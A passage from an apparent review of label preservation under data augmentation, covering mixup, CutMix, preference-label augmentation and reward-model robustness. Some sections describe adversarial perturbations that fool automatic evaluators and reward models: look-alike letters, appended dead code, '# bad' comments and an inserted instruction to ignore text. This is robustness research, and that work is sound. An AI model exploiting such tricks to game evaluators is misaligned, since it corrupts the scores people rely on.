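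In 74% of cases, the amount of sharp detail in each photograph predicted which source more people named. No property of the photographs could have predicted this if people had named both sources equally often for each blend. A label of 0.5 and 0.5 is therefore wrong for many of these blends if it is meant to give the share of people who would name each source. People might have recognised more if they had looked for longer.

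Another 300 people saw pictures blended in a different way. A mathematical method called the Fourier transform splits a photograph into waves, each with a strength and a position. The researchers combined the strengths from one photograph with the positions from another. People recognised the photograph that supplied the positions in 54.7% of trials and never recognised the one that supplied the strengths.

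More recent work blends ideas instead of pixels. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, blended the embeddings of the phrases "a duck" and "a rabbit", and an image generator drew 300 pictures from the results. People had to answer "duck" or "rabbit" for each picture. The researchers then fitted the curve

share who say "rabbit" = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(λ − m)))

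where λ is the weight on "rabbit", a is the steepness of the curve and m is the weight at which people split evenly. A mixup label would be accurate only if the share equalled λ at every weight.

The human value of m was closer to 0.5 than the values for eight image classifiers, which tended to answer "rabbit" too readily. Most of the classifiers also switched between the two answers more abruptly than people did. A classifier that relabels blends in place of people would therefore introduce its own errors. The forced choice is a weakness of the study because participants couldn't report that a picture looked like neither animal.

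Some disagreement about such pictures comes from consistent differences between people, not just carelessness. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated 19,943 images of digits on the boundaries between a neural network's classes and collected 116,715 judgements from 246 people. By adjusting models to individual participants, the researchers could predict which images two people would read differently and make new images that divided them. A share of 0.5 may therefore mean that half of people consistently see one digit and the other half see another, even if nobody feels unsure.

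### Training on the weights people gave

Collins and colleagues also tested whether human labels for blends produce better models. They trained two kinds of network on 7,000 ordinary photographs plus the 2,070 blends, and changed only the labels of the blends. They then compared the networks' predictions for 3,000 unblended photographs with human soft labels, using cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = −Σ p(c) log q(c)

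Here p(c) is the share of people who chose class c, and q(c) is the probability the network assigned to that class. A lower score is better, and confident mistakes raise the score the most.

| Labels on the 2,070 blends | Cross-entropy (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| No blends used | 2.02 ± 0.12 |
| Random | 2.11 ± 0.13 |
| Equal probability for every class | 2.16 ± 0.14 |
| Standard mixup | 1.65 ± 0.11 |
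| Average human weights | 1.78 ± 0.12 |
| Average human weights, softened by reported uncertainty | 1.48 ± 0.06 |

Replacing mixup's weights with the average human weights made the result slightly worse, though the intervals overlap and the difference could be due to chance. Adding people's reported uncertainty gave the best result. When people were less confident about a blend, the researchers spread more of its label's probability from the two source classes across all ten.

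The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from knowing which blends people found difficult. Softer labels can reduce overconfidence whatever their source, and the study didn't soften the standard mixup labels by the same amount for comparison. The researchers had also tuned the amount of softening on separate photographs, an advantage the mixup labels didn't have. Softness alone isn't enough, however, since equal probabilities for every class did badly.

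As with random crops, people can't label every blend made during training. The researchers therefore fitted an S-shaped curve to the human answers for each pair of classes and used it to convert every λ into a human-like weight. Cross-entropy was 1.16 with these curves and 1.15 with standard mixup, a difference much smaller than the margin of error. The curves left out uncertainty, and each was fitted to answers for only 46 blends.

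The human answers show that mixup's labels often fail to describe what people see. For training a model to perform well on ordinary photographs, these labels still worked about as well as the average human weights. Testing a model on blends requires labels that match what people see, because otherwise a model that identifies only a bird in the bird and cat blend would score lower for giving the same answer as people.

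Blended labels can also change what a model learns about unblended examples. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives an example with a single input that is either −1 or 1. The label is "yes" for a quarter of the examples at −1 and three quarters of those at 1. A simple model, a logistic curve, reproduces these frequencies exactly with ordinary training. Mixup adds blends between −1 and 1 whose average labels lie on a straight line. The curve can't match that line, so a slightly flatter curve fits best. If both inputs are equally common, the model predicts about 25.2% and 74.8%. This distortion is tiny, but it proves that mixup can pull a model away from the correct probabilities even with unlimited training.

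### When a blend lands on a real example

Suppose a model classifies plain squares as black, grey or white, with brightness values of 0, 50 and 100. An even blend of a black square and a white one has a brightness of 50, so it is identical to a real grey square, but mixup labels it half black and half white. If the square appears equally often with each label in the training data, the model's best prediction is 0.5 grey, 0.25 black and 0.25 white, although everyone would call the square grey.

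Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, call this problem manifold intrusion. The manifold is the set of all inputs that have a genuine label, and a blend intrudes when it falls in that set but has the wrong label. For example, they show equal blends of a handwritten 1 and a handwritten 5 that look like an 8. They also prove that mixup's rule must fail when a blend of two classes coincides with a real example. The proof assumes that every real example has exactly one correct label, which the blend's label can't match because mixup splits it between two classes.

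With its default setting, mixup increased the error rate on four of the eight image datasets tested. On handwritten digits, the error rate rose from 0.52% to 0.57%. An alternative, AdaMixUp, trains one network to set a range of mixing weights for each pair of images and a second to distinguish blends from real images. The first network learns to set weights that keep the blends recognisably artificial. AdaMixUp had a lower error rate than ordinary training on all eight datasets. Removing the second network raised its error rate on CIFAR-100 from 21.0% to 24.8%.

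Ratner and colleagues trained a network to make altered images look real, whereas AdaMixUp is designed to find blends to which no real label applies. If it succeeds, people shown a blend should answer "none of these". The blend's label then only specifies how the model should behave between real examples, so people's answers can't show it to be false.

*Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) reduces the problem more simply, by giving blends of very different examples less influence on training. In the example of the squares, a blend of black and white would have less influence than a blend of black and grey.

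It is less clear how often intrusion happens. *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples* (2023) measured the distance from each blend's embedding to the nearest real example of a class that wasn't in the blend. On CIFAR-100, the average was between 0.45 and 0.47 for five blending methods, and the paper suggests that most blends fall in the large empty spaces between classes. But these averages don't rule out a few cases of intrusion. The measure also ignores the two source classes, so it would miss an even blend of a bird and a cat that looks only like a bird. Only people can judge whether a blend in an empty part of a model's embedding space looks like a familiar object.

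Such errors matter more when there is more original data. *WeMix* (Xu, Noy and colleagues, 2020) compares theoretical upper limits on a model's error after training on original or blended data. By this comparison, blends stop being worthwhile when the squared gap between their labels and the correct ones exceeds roughly a constant times log(n)/n, where n is the number of original examples. Raising n from 1,000 to 100,000 makes the tolerable gap nearly eight times smaller. This is only a rough guide, because actual errors may be well below the upper limits.

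### Patches, where area is a poor guide to content

Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, criticise mixup's images as unnatural. Their method cuts a rectangle out of one photograph and fills the hole with the same region of another:

x̃ = M ⊙ x₁ + (1 − M) ⊙ x₂

M is a grid with a 1 for each pixel kept from the first photograph and a 0 for each pixel replaced, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The label is again λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂, but λ is now the share of the image's area that comes from the first photograph. On ImageNet, CutMix lowered ResNet-50's error rate from 23.7% to 21.4%, while mixup lowered it to 22.6%.

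If a patch from a cat photograph covers a quarter of a dog photograph, the blended image is labeled 0.75 dog and 0.25 cat. The patch may show only the sofa behind the cat, so that the blended image contains no cat. It may instead show the cat's face and cover the dog's, and most people would then probably say "cat". If both animals are plainly visible, everyone will report a dog and a cat, so the weights won't match anyone's answer.

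Wang, Gu and Lu (2025), in *TdAttenMix*, used records of where people looked while identifying objects in photographs to calculate how much visual attention each source contributed to a blend. For example, suppose a patch from a dog photograph covers a quarter of the blend and includes the areas that received 80% of people's attention in that photograph. The rest of the blend shows the parts of a bird photograph that received 90% of the attention in that one. The dog label's weight is then 0.8/(0.8 + 0.9), or 0.47, instead of 0.25, the patch's share of the area.

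On a scale from 0 to 100, CutMix's area-based weights differed from the gaze-based ones by 26.2 points on average. Three methods that use a computer to estimate which areas are important differed by 18.4 to 19.0 points. Area is the worse guide, but even the best method differed substantially from the gaze-based weights. Gaze also isn't the same as a label, since one glance at a beak may be enough to identify a bird. The people whose gaze was recorded saw only the original photographs, not the blends.

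A direct test is to show people the finished blends without the labels and ask them to tick every class they can see. This is easier with patches than with mixup, because each part of a patched picture is still sharp. Counting how often people find neither, one or both of the source classes would show how often the label names a class that isn't visible.

### Blends that nobody can read

Mixup for text usually blends embeddings, because averaging the letters of two sentences would produce nonsense. The result is a list of numbers with no corresponding sentence, so people can't answer the labelling question about it. They can only check whether the example was blended as described.

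Some image methods also blend a network's internal representations. When Guo and colleagues moved AdaMixUp's blending from the pixels to a late layer of the network, the error rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 3.5% to 4.9%, and the part of the system that detects intrusions did much worse. The researchers suggest that images that look different to people may be harder to tell apart in that layer.

In *inversedMixup*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to translate a classifier's embeddings into a form that a language model can use, so that the language model could write a readable sentence for each text blend. Their examples come from TREC, a set of questions labelled by the type of answer they need. An even blend of "What is the Milky Way?" (a description) and "What year was Mercury discovered?" (a number) became "What is the name of this planet?" The answer to that question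 is the name of a thing, so the question belongs to a different class from either source.

Uneven blends also produced wrong labels. In one example, the researchers gave a weight of 0.9 to a question about which state has a certain motto (a location) and 0.1 to one about Elvis Presley's age when he died (a number). The language model generated a question about the motto of the United States Air Force, which the researchers classed as a description. They also used GPT-4o to check 100 of the generated sentences, and the check found fewer wrong labels as one source became more dominant.

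This result is partly due to the task, because a readable question usually asks for one type of answer. A label that is half "description" and half "number" will therefore be wrong for almost any sentence the language model writes. Kong and colleagues had a language model give each sentence a single new label instead, and classifiers trained on these labels did better than those trained on the blended labels at every mixing weight they tried.

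The sentence is also only the language model's interpretation of the blend, so some of the errors may come from the translation rather than the blending. Relabelling sentences that the same system makes from unblended embeddings would provide a baseline.

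## Testing preference labels

A preference label records which of two items a person judged to be better. The items might be two answers to the same question or two clips of a robot at work. After augmentation alters one or both items, the original label is correct only if the same item is still better.

Assuming that augmentation preserves a preference label is riskier than assuming it preserves a class label, because a preference label records a difference between two items. An enthusiastic film review can lose much of its enthusiasm and still be positive. But if two answers are almost equally good, one clumsy phrase can make the better one worse than the other, even though both are still good. The change has to be ranking-preserving, which means it may alter the quality of both items but must not change which one is better.

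### How much change a ranking can survive

The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, gives each item a score, s, and uses the difference between two scores to predict how often people will prefer one item to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

The margin is the difference s_A − s_B. A margin of 0 means people split evenly, a margin of 1 means 73% prefer A, and a margin of 3 means 95% do.

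Suppose A is better by a margin of m. An edit changes A's score by d_A and B's score by d_B. The new margin is

m + d_A − d_B

so the ranking is safe whenever the two changes differ by less than m. The edit can make both items much worse without reversing their order, as long as it harms them about equally.

For example, if answer A scores 5.0 and answer B scores 4.8, about 55% of people prefer A. Typos that lower both scores by 2 points leave that share unchanged. If the typos lower A's score by 2 points but B's by only 1.7, A scores 3.0 and B 3.1, and the preference reverses. If B had scored 3.0 at the start, the same typos would only have reduced the share who prefer A from 88% to 85%.

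Even before anyone added a typo, 45% of people would have rejected the label on the close pair. Baseline disagreement for preference labels therefore depends heavily on the margin.

### Why the same edit can affect two items differently

Making the same kind of change to both items can change their scores by different amounts. *Unveiling the Achilles' Heel of NLG Evaluators* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains why replacing words is riskier for quality judgements than for sentiment labels. If a program changes "movie" to "dish" in "That's my favorite movie", the sentence is still positive, but it no longer makes sense as a reply in a conversation about a film. A reply that was already irrelevant can't get much worse. Word replacement will therefore tend to lower the better reply's score more and narrow the gap between the two scores.

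The researchers tested programs that score replies automatically. An attack succeeded if a good reply was still good after being altered but got a low score, or if a bad reply was still bad but got a high one. On PersonaChat, a set of casual conversations, the word-replacement attack TextFooler succeeded on an average of 5% of good replies and 38% of bad ones.

One likely reason for the gap is that the replacements spoiled many good replies, in which case their low scores were correct. But the scoring programs may also have been more prone to errors in one direction. A language model, PaLM 2, classified the replies as good or not.

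Chen and colleagues' own method, AdvEval, has a language model repeatedly rewrite a reply using feedback from a judge and the program under attack. Its success rates on PersonaChat were 79% and 90%. PaLM 2 was both the writer and the judge in this test, so it could have approved its own mistakes. Chen and colleagues therefore also checked labels by hand.

### Cropping clips of behaviour

Preference labels can teach a robot what people want. A person watches two short clips and chooses the better one. A program learns per-step rewards that explain these choices, and the robot then learns to collect as much reward as possible.

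*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) crops clips to reduce the number of choices people have to make. In most of the experiments, each clip has 60 steps. For each labelled pair, a program picks a length between 45 and 55 steps and cuts both clips to that length, but chooses a separate random starting point for each. The lengths have to match because the model adds up the rewards in a clip and uses the totals as Bradley-Terry scores, so a longer clip could score higher just by having more steps.

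The cropped pair keeps the original preference. Park and colleagues base this on the intuition that a person's preference may stay the same if the clips are slightly shorter or start at slightly different times. That is reasonable for a steady activity such as walking. If one robot earns a reward of *a* at every step and the other earns *b*, cutting both clips from 60 steps to 45 changes their totals from 60*a* and 60*b* to 45*a* and 45*b*, and the same robot still has the larger total.

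The assumption fails if most of the reward comes at one moment. Suppose one clip has rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 9, perhaps because the robot opens a window in the last step, and the other has 2, 2, 2 and 2. The first clip has the higher total, 12 to 8. Cropping out the last step reduces the totals to 3 and 6, and the share of people who prefer the first clip falls from 98% to 5% under the Bradley-Terry model. The preference reverses despite the large original margin because the crop removes 9 points from the first clip and only 2 from the second.

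The separate starting points add another risk. If one clip has rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 9 and the other has 1, 1, 1 and 7, the first is better. But if the program keeps the first three steps of the better clip and the last three of the other, the better clip has the lower total, 3 compared with 9.

If every reward is between 0 and 1 and the program removes k steps from each clip, each total falls by between 0 and k. The two changes can't differ by more than k, so any pair with a margin above k keeps its ranking. SURF removes at most 15 steps from a 60-step clip, so under these conditions every pair with a margin above 15 keeps its ranking.

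On a simulated task in which a robot arm opens a window, SURF needed 400 preference labels to match a system with access to the true rewards, while the method it builds on needed about 2,500. Part of this gain came from a separate technique in which the model labels extra pairs itself, but cropping alone also helped in several tests.

These results don't show that the labels were still correct after cropping. The choices between clips came from a simulated person, a program that compared the clips' true total rewards. The same program could easily have relabelled every cropped pair as a test, but Park and colleagues don't report doing this.

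Cropping can cause the same problem in photographs. In some datasets, people look at a reference image and two altered versions, then choose the version that looks more like the reference. Lew, Jung and colleagues (2026) argue in *FoMo* that mirroring or rotating the images is safe, but that cropping can contradict the recorded choice because people judged the whole images. Suppose one version is perfect except for a large smear in one corner, and the other is slightly blurred all over. If people chose the blurred version, a crop that leaves out the corner makes their choice wrong. The researchers did not test this argument with people.

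### The 28 changes in reWordBench

For text, the main use of preference labels is to train reward models, which score a chatbot's responses. Developers use these scores to compare chatbots and to train them. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested whether reward models still choose the better response after changes that shouldn't matter. They started from RewardBench, a standard test that gives a better and a worse response to each prompt, and applied 28 changes:

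- Nine use fixed templates. They add quotation marks, spaces around punctuation, a random Twitter handle or web address, or empty phrases such as "and true is true". Others encode the prompt in a simple cipher, or insert the better response next to the prompt with an instruction to ignore it.
- Ten imitate everyday noise. They include paraphrasing, back-translation, converting text to speech and back, five kinds of typing error, deleting a word, and replacing letters with characters from other alphabets that look the same.
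- Nine target particular subjects, including code and mathematics. For example, one shortens the variable names in a program, and another swaps the format in which two answers to a maths problem present their results.

Wu and colleagues claim only that the ranking should hold, not that each response should keep its score. Putting ten quotation marks on each side of a response leaves its meaning intact but looks odd, so a slightly lower score would be fair. If both responses get the quotation marks, however, both should lose about the same amount. With R as the reward model's score, x as the prompt, and a and b as the two responses, the requirement is

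R(x, a) > R(x, b) exactly when R(T(x), T(a)) > R(T(x), T(b))

This test is fair only if people's preferences stay the same after the change. For back-translation, speech conversion and word deletion, the researchers required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the original and altered text. As explained earlier, such thresholds often miss small edits that reverse the meaning. For paraphrases, they relied on instructing a language model to keep the meaning exactly the same. They report that the results looked reasonable in "some small-scale manual checks" but give no figures.

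In some of the paper's own examples, the label may no longer be right after augmentation. One prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The better response is "Dolphin and shark", and the worse one names three kinds of animal. Conversion to speech and back turned the better response into "Dolphin in Shark." and the worse one into a readable sentence about "sharps, whales and dolphins". It isn't obvious that people would still prefer the dolphin and shark response.

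Deleting a word can do more damage. If the program deleted "two" from that prompt, naming three animals would no longer be a mistake, and the longer response might well be better, even if neither response changed.

### What the drops in accuracy show

Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models. The table shows how much some of the changes reduced accuracy, the share of pairs for which a model chose the response labelled as better. It also shows whether there is good reason to expect people's ranking to stay the same after each change.

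| Change | Should the ranking hold? | Drop in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Letters replaced with look-alikes | Yes, because readers see the same text | 20 to 39 for most models |
| Quotation marks around everything | Yes, because both responses gain the same clutter | 2 at most |
| Each program followed by the other one, in a place where it never runs | Yes, if the question is which program works | 17 to 78 |
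| Maths answers swap formats | Yes, if the question is which answer is right | 23 at most |
| "# bad" after every line of both programs | Probably, because both get the same comment | 20 at most |
| "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the faulty one | Doubtful | 35 to 86 |
| Paraphrase by a language model | Doubtful | 8 to 16 for most models |
| One word deleted from the prompt and from each response | Doubtful | 4 at most |

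The comments after "#" don't affect how a program runs, so they can't change which program works. But labellers may have been asked which response is better overall, and someone could reasonably mark down correct code with "# bad" on every line. Adding "# bad" to both programs should affect their scores about equally, but adding "# bad" to one and "# good" to the other pushes the scores in opposite directions, so it is the most likely to reverse their ranking.

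The safe changes are enough to show that the reward models were unreliable. Nobody can see the difference between a Latin "e" and a Cyrillic one, so people's preferences can't explain a drop of 39 points. The extra code never runs because it comes after a command that ends the program, yet most of the models fell below 50%, the score they would have got by guessing.

In RewardBench's maths problems, the correct answer always appeared in a box and the wrong one under the heading "# Answer". Swapping the formats reduced one model's accuracy from 95% to 73%, presumably because the model had learned to favour the box.

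Paraphrasing is harder to interpret. Suppose a model agrees with people's preferences on a share *a* of pairs, both before and after a change. If the change reverses people's preference in a share *f* of pairs, unrelated to the model's mistakes, the model's measured accuracy will fall by

f(2a − 1)

One model's accuracy fell from 91% to 75% after paraphrasing. False labels alone could explain the drop if the paraphrases had reversed about 20% of the preferences. That seems high, but nobody measured the true rate. At a rate of 5%, false labels would still account for about a quarter of the drop.

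The small drop after deleting words doesn't show that deletion preserves the label, because a model insensitive to the missing word would give the same answer even if the correct label had changed.

### Training a reward model on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues also used paraphrases to make a reward model more consistent. They trained it on responses that people had scored, along with a paraphrase of each response, and minimised the average of

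(R(x, y) − s)² + α(R(x, y) − R(x, y′))²

Here y is the original response, s is its human score, y′ is the paraphrase, and α sets the importance of consistency. The first part rewards the model for matching the human score. The second penalises it for scoring the paraphrase differently from the original. For comparison, the researchers trained another model with the human score copied to the paraphrase. The table shows how many percentage points each model's accuracy fell from RewardBench to the altered pairs.

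| Type of test | No paraphrases | Copied scores | Consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 15.3 | 12.2 | 7.9 |
| Difficult chat | 16.6 | 12.9 | 8.7 |
| Safety | 9.2 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 20.7 | 18.2 | 15.8 |

Part of the improvement came from lower accuracy on the unaltered pairs, which fell from 93.6% to 90.5% for chat. But accuracy on the altered pairs rose in every category except safety.

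Both methods assume that a paraphrase is as good as the original. If the paraphrase is clumsier or leaves out a detail, the penalty trains the model to ignore a real difference in quality.

Paraphrasing may have reversed some preferences in difficult chat, where responses differ subtly. The penalty cut the drop caused by paraphrasing from 5.0 points to 1.4 for ordinary chat, but only from 6.6 to 6.4 for difficult chat. If some preferences did reverse, no amount of consistency training should remove the drop. Alternatively, the model may just have been worse at subtle comparisons. Asking people to relabel the paraphrased pairs would help show which explanation is right.

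### Cancelling the side effects of a rewrite

Researchers sometimes want to change one quality of a response, such as its sentiment, without changing anything else. A language model asked to do this may also correct typos or tidy the formatting. Comparing the rewrite with the original then measures all the changes together.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, address this by rewriting twice. Their aim is to measure how strongly a reward model responds to a quality such as sentiment. For a positive response y, the language model first makes it negative, then makes the result positive again. RATE compares the two rewrites and ignores the original:

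effect of positive sentiment = R(positive rewrite of the negative rewrite) − R(negative rewrite)

Suppose a reward model starts from 5 points, adds 2 for positive sentiment and subtracts 1 for typos. The original is positive but has typos, so it scores 6. The negative rewrite has no typos and scores 5. Comparing these two suggests that positive sentiment is worth 1 point. The second rewrite is positive, has no typos either, and scores 7. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of 2 points, because both have had their typos fixed.

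Reber and colleagues prove that the average of these differences is correct if the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and change the score by the same amount whatever the sentiment. If the language model also made its positive rewrites longer, and the reward model gave half a point for the extra length, the second rewrite would score 7.5 and the estimated effect would be 2.5.

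A pair of rewrites is also a better starting point for a preference dataset than an original paired with a rewrite, because the side effects of rewriting should change both scores by about the same amount. But RATE measures what a reward model prefers, so only human raters can show whether people would rank the two rewrites the same way.

### Labels that assume a tie or an unchanged preference

Some methods make new pairs and assign the preference by a rule. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called Crome. A language model improves or worsens an answer in one respect, such as accuracy. Crome labels an improved answer as better than the original and a worsened one as worse. It also takes two answers to one question, puts them under an unrelated question and labels them a tie, on the grounds that both are now useless. An earlier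 method, RRM (2024), pairs an answer to the question with an answer to a different question and labels the first as better.

The table sets out what these rules assume and gives examples of how they could fail.

| New pair | Assigned label | How the label could be false |
|---|---|---|
| An answer and an improved version | Improved version is better | The rewrite fixes one fact but adds an error |
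| An answer and a worsened version | Original is better | The rewrite barely changes the answer |
| Two answers under an unrelated question | Tie | One is a polite refusal, which people may prefer to an irrelevant recipe |
| An answer and a reply to another question | Answer is better | The answer contains dangerous advice and the other reply is harmless |
| An answer and its paraphrase | Tie | The paraphrase loses a detail |

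Srivastava and colleagues also tried paraphrase ties, but warn that rewriting an answer can accidentally change its quality. Ties under unrelated questions avoid this problem because they require no rewriting.

Training with Crome raised one reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench to 87.8%, compared with 82.5% for RRM and 81.2% with no added pairs. On a reconstruction of reWordBench, the corresponding figures were 72.7%, 64.7% and 60.0%. The added pairs were useful, but these scores don't measure how many had correct labels. The doubtful changes in reWordBench also make its scores less certain.

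Crome's filter could increase the share of false labels. It keeps a new pair only if an existing reward model's prediction differs from the assigned label by more than 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. The filter is meant to select pairs the model can still learn from, but the prediction can also differ from the label because the label is false.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 new pairs have false labels. The filter might keep 45 of those 50 but only 250 of the 950 correct pairs, because the model already handles the other 700. The share of false labels would then rise from 5% to 15%. Crome also runs automatic quality checks on its pairs, such as scoring fluency, but a fluent answer can still have the wrong preference label. People should therefore relabel a sample drawn after filtering.

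Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, use people's explanations instead. They ask someone to choose between two mushrooms and say which features mattered. They assume that any feature the person didn't mention is irrelevant, swap its values between the two mushrooms and keep the preference. For example, if someone prefers mushroom (0, 1) to mushroom (10, 2) because of the first number, which might stand for poison, they add a pair in which (0, 2) is preferred to (10, 1).

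People may leave out features that matter a little. Let M be the winner's advantage on the features the person mentioned and U its advantage on the others. The original margin is M + U. Swapping all the unmentioned features turns U into −U, so the new margin is

M − U

The preference holds only if M is greater than U. Suppose the winner is ahead by 3 points on colour, which the person mentioned, and by 1.5 points on each of three unmentioned features, so M is 3 and U is 4.5. The original margin is 7.5, but swapping all three unmentioned features makes it −1.5. Peng and colleagues create a new pair for every possible combination of swaps, so three unmentioned features produce seven new pairs from one human answer. Asking the person about a few of these pairs would be a quick test.

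Lew and colleagues calculate a new label for each image instead of inheriting a preference. Their program alters a photograph with a diffusion model and uses the amount of noise added as the label, because more noise should make the result look less like the original. They also give a formula for recalculating the label after a crop. It assumes that noise affects every part of a picture equally, so it may be wrong for a crop of plain sky that looks the same in both versions.

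The researchers checked the uncropped labels with both models and people, and the test with people is stronger evidence. For the model test, they compared the labels for 20,000 pairs of images with the distances from four established similarity models. The rank correlations were between 0.90 and 0.93, where 1 means identical order.

### Relabelling pairs

In the human test, 28 people compared two pairs of images at a time and chose the pair whose images looked more alike. The researchers grouped the 250 comparisons by the gap between the two labels, measured in steps of the generator.

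| Gap between the labels | Answers that matched the label | Comparisons where the majority matched it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 steps | 64.3% | 69.4% |
| 11–20 steps | 90.0% | 94.0% |
| 21–30 steps | 97.0% | 100% |
| 31–40 steps | 99.5% | 100% |
| 41–50 steps | 99.8% | 100% |

Across all the comparisons, 90.2% of answers matched the label. That average hides the fact that the majority disagreed with the label in about three in ten of the closest comparisons. Tests of augmented preferences should therefore report results by margin too. One way to run such a test is:

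1. Have several people compare each source pair, and use the share who prefer the better item to sort the pairs into groups from close to clear. If p is that share, the Bradley-Terry margin is ln(p / (1 − p)), so a share of 80% gives a margin of about 1.4. Use new answers to measure baseline disagreement. Otherwise, pairs that reached the clear group by luck will make the baseline look too low.

2. Have people label the source pair and the altered pair under the same conditions, without seeing the recorded preference. Different people should see the two versions. If the augmentation changed the prompt, show the changed prompt.

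3. Allow "about equal" and "cannot tell" as answers. A pair that has become a tie is different from one that has reversed.

4. Randomly swap which item comes first. Suppose one answer in five is simply "the first one", while the other answers favour the better item 60% of the time. The better item will win 68% of the time if it always comes first and 48% if it always comes second.

5. For each margin group, report how often people reversed the recorded preference on the altered pairs and on the originals, with ties and unreadable pairs listed separately.

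For clear pairs, researchers can then use the earlier correction for baseline disagreement. If people reject 5% of the original preferences and 8% of the altered ones, the corrected reversal rate is about 3%.

The correction works badly for close pairs. Suppose people reject 40% of the original preferences and 48% of the altered ones, with 500 answers for each. The formula gives a reversal rate of 40%, with a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. The same answers could also occur if no preference reversed but every pair became closer, with the share of people who prefer the better item falling from 60% to 52%.

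More answers per pair would help, but measuring one pair's share to within five percentage points takes nearly 400 answers. For close pairs, reporting the change in the share is usually more useful than estimating how many preferences reversed.

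## What wrong labels do to training and test scores, and how to handle them

Researchers often defend an augmentation by showing that training on the variants made a model more accurate. This shows that the variants were useful, but, as with the mirrored cattle photographs, a model's score is a poor test of whether the labels are true. Accuracy can rise even when the augmentation makes many labels false. False labels do more direct damage in a test set, where each one can cause a correct answer to be counted as a mistake.

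### Seven changes to children's answers

Kovatchev and colleagues, whose relabelling figures appeared earlier, measured label preservation and training benefit for the same seven changes. Their task was to score children's written answers to questions about what characters in stories and silent films think and feel. Each answer gets 0 (fail), 1 (partial) or 2 (pass). The original data contained 11,311 answers from children aged 7 to 14, and each change added 4,125 variants.

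Two trained annotators relabelled a sample of each kind in shuffled order. The researchers then trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on the original answers plus the variants from one change. They tested it on held-out answers from the same data and on 10,320 answers from children in a later study, all unaltered. They kept variants of the held-out answers out of training. The scores are macro F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that counts rare classes as much as common ones.

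| Change | Labels preserved | Too incoherent to score | Score on the original data | Score on the later study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | – | – | 0.925 | 0.889 |
| Adding a phrase such as "I think" | 96% | 1% | 0.946 | 0.893 |
| Swapping neighbouring words | 94.5% | 3.5% | 0.947 | 0.891 |
| Synonyms that experts chose for each question | 94% | 2% | 0.947 | 0.892 |
| Synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database | 83% | 10% | 0.947 | 0.894 |
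| Similar words according to FastText embeddings | 77% | 10% | 0.942 | 0.890 |
| Synonyms from PPDB, a paraphrase database | 73% | 12% | 0.946 | 0.893 |
| Similar words according to GloVe embeddings | 68% | 17% | 0.942 | 0.891 |

Every change improved both scores, including GloVe, which made about a third of its labels wrong. WordNet made 17% wrong and still did as well as adding a phrase, which made 4% wrong.

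Kovatchev and colleagues report a correlation between label quality and performance but give no coefficient. They tested rankings that combined results from two kinds of classifier and two input formats. The three changes that preserved at least 94% of labels ranked significantly better than the other four, although the researchers call the absolute difference relatively small. The correlation between the scores in the table and the share of labels preserved is about 0.70 for the original data and 0.19 for the later study. Seven changes are too few for a precise figure, but nobody could have identified the change with the most false labels from these scores.

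The amount of data mattered more than its quality. Combining the three better changes raised the scores to 0.985 and 0.898, while combining the four worse changes in a similar way gave 0.978 and 0.895.

Some of the improvement may have come from more balanced training data, because the researchers drew equal numbers of variants for every combination of question and score. Some may also have come from extra training steps, since a larger dataset usually means more of them. The study didn't include a comparison with repeated copies of the original answers, which would have separated these effects from the benefit of new wording.

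### Why a model can learn from false labels

One reason is dilution. About 1,320 of the 4,125 GloVe variants probably had a false label or made no sense, but these made up only 9% of the training set.

Another is that random errors tend to cancel out. Suppose there are two classes and augmentation flips a share f of labels at random. If p is the probability that "positive" is correct for a given input, the share of such inputs labelled positive will be

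(1 − f)p + f(1 − p) = f + (1 − 2f)p

If f is below one half, this probability is above one half exactly when p is. With enough data, a model will therefore still predict the right answer, but with less confidence. When f is 0.2 and p is 1, it will learn a probability of 0.8. With ten classes and evenly spread errors, the right class is still the most common label even if 80% of labels are false, because it has 20% of the labels and each wrong class has about 9%.

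Augmentation's errors are often systematic, however. A program that deletes "not" turns many complaints into sentences such as "The food was good", all labelled negative. The overall flip rate may be only 2%, but the false label could be common enough among short sentences of praise to change what the model learns. Cropped images of cars similarly taught a classifier to call wheels "car".

Variants can also act as regularisation, making the training data harder to memorise so that a model learns more general patterns. *Data Augmentation using Random Image Cropping and Patching for Deep CNNs* (Takahashi, Matsubara and Uehara, 2018) introduced RICAP, which crops four photographs and fits the pieces together into one image. Each source's weight in the label is its share of the area, as in CutMix. On CIFAR-10, RICAP cut a network's error rate from 3.89% to 2.85%. When the researchers used only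 the label of the largest piece, leaving out anything visible in the other three, the error rate was 3.33%, so the varied images helped more than the incomplete labels hurt.

Takahashi and colleagues argue that even a piece of an image that leaves out the labelled object can teach a network something useful. If a piece of an aeroplane photograph shows only sky, the network learns to associate sky with aeroplanes. Birds also appear against the sky, so the network will associate sky with both classes and with few others. Although the label "aeroplane" doesn't describe what the piece shows, it correctly records which kind of photograph the piece came from.

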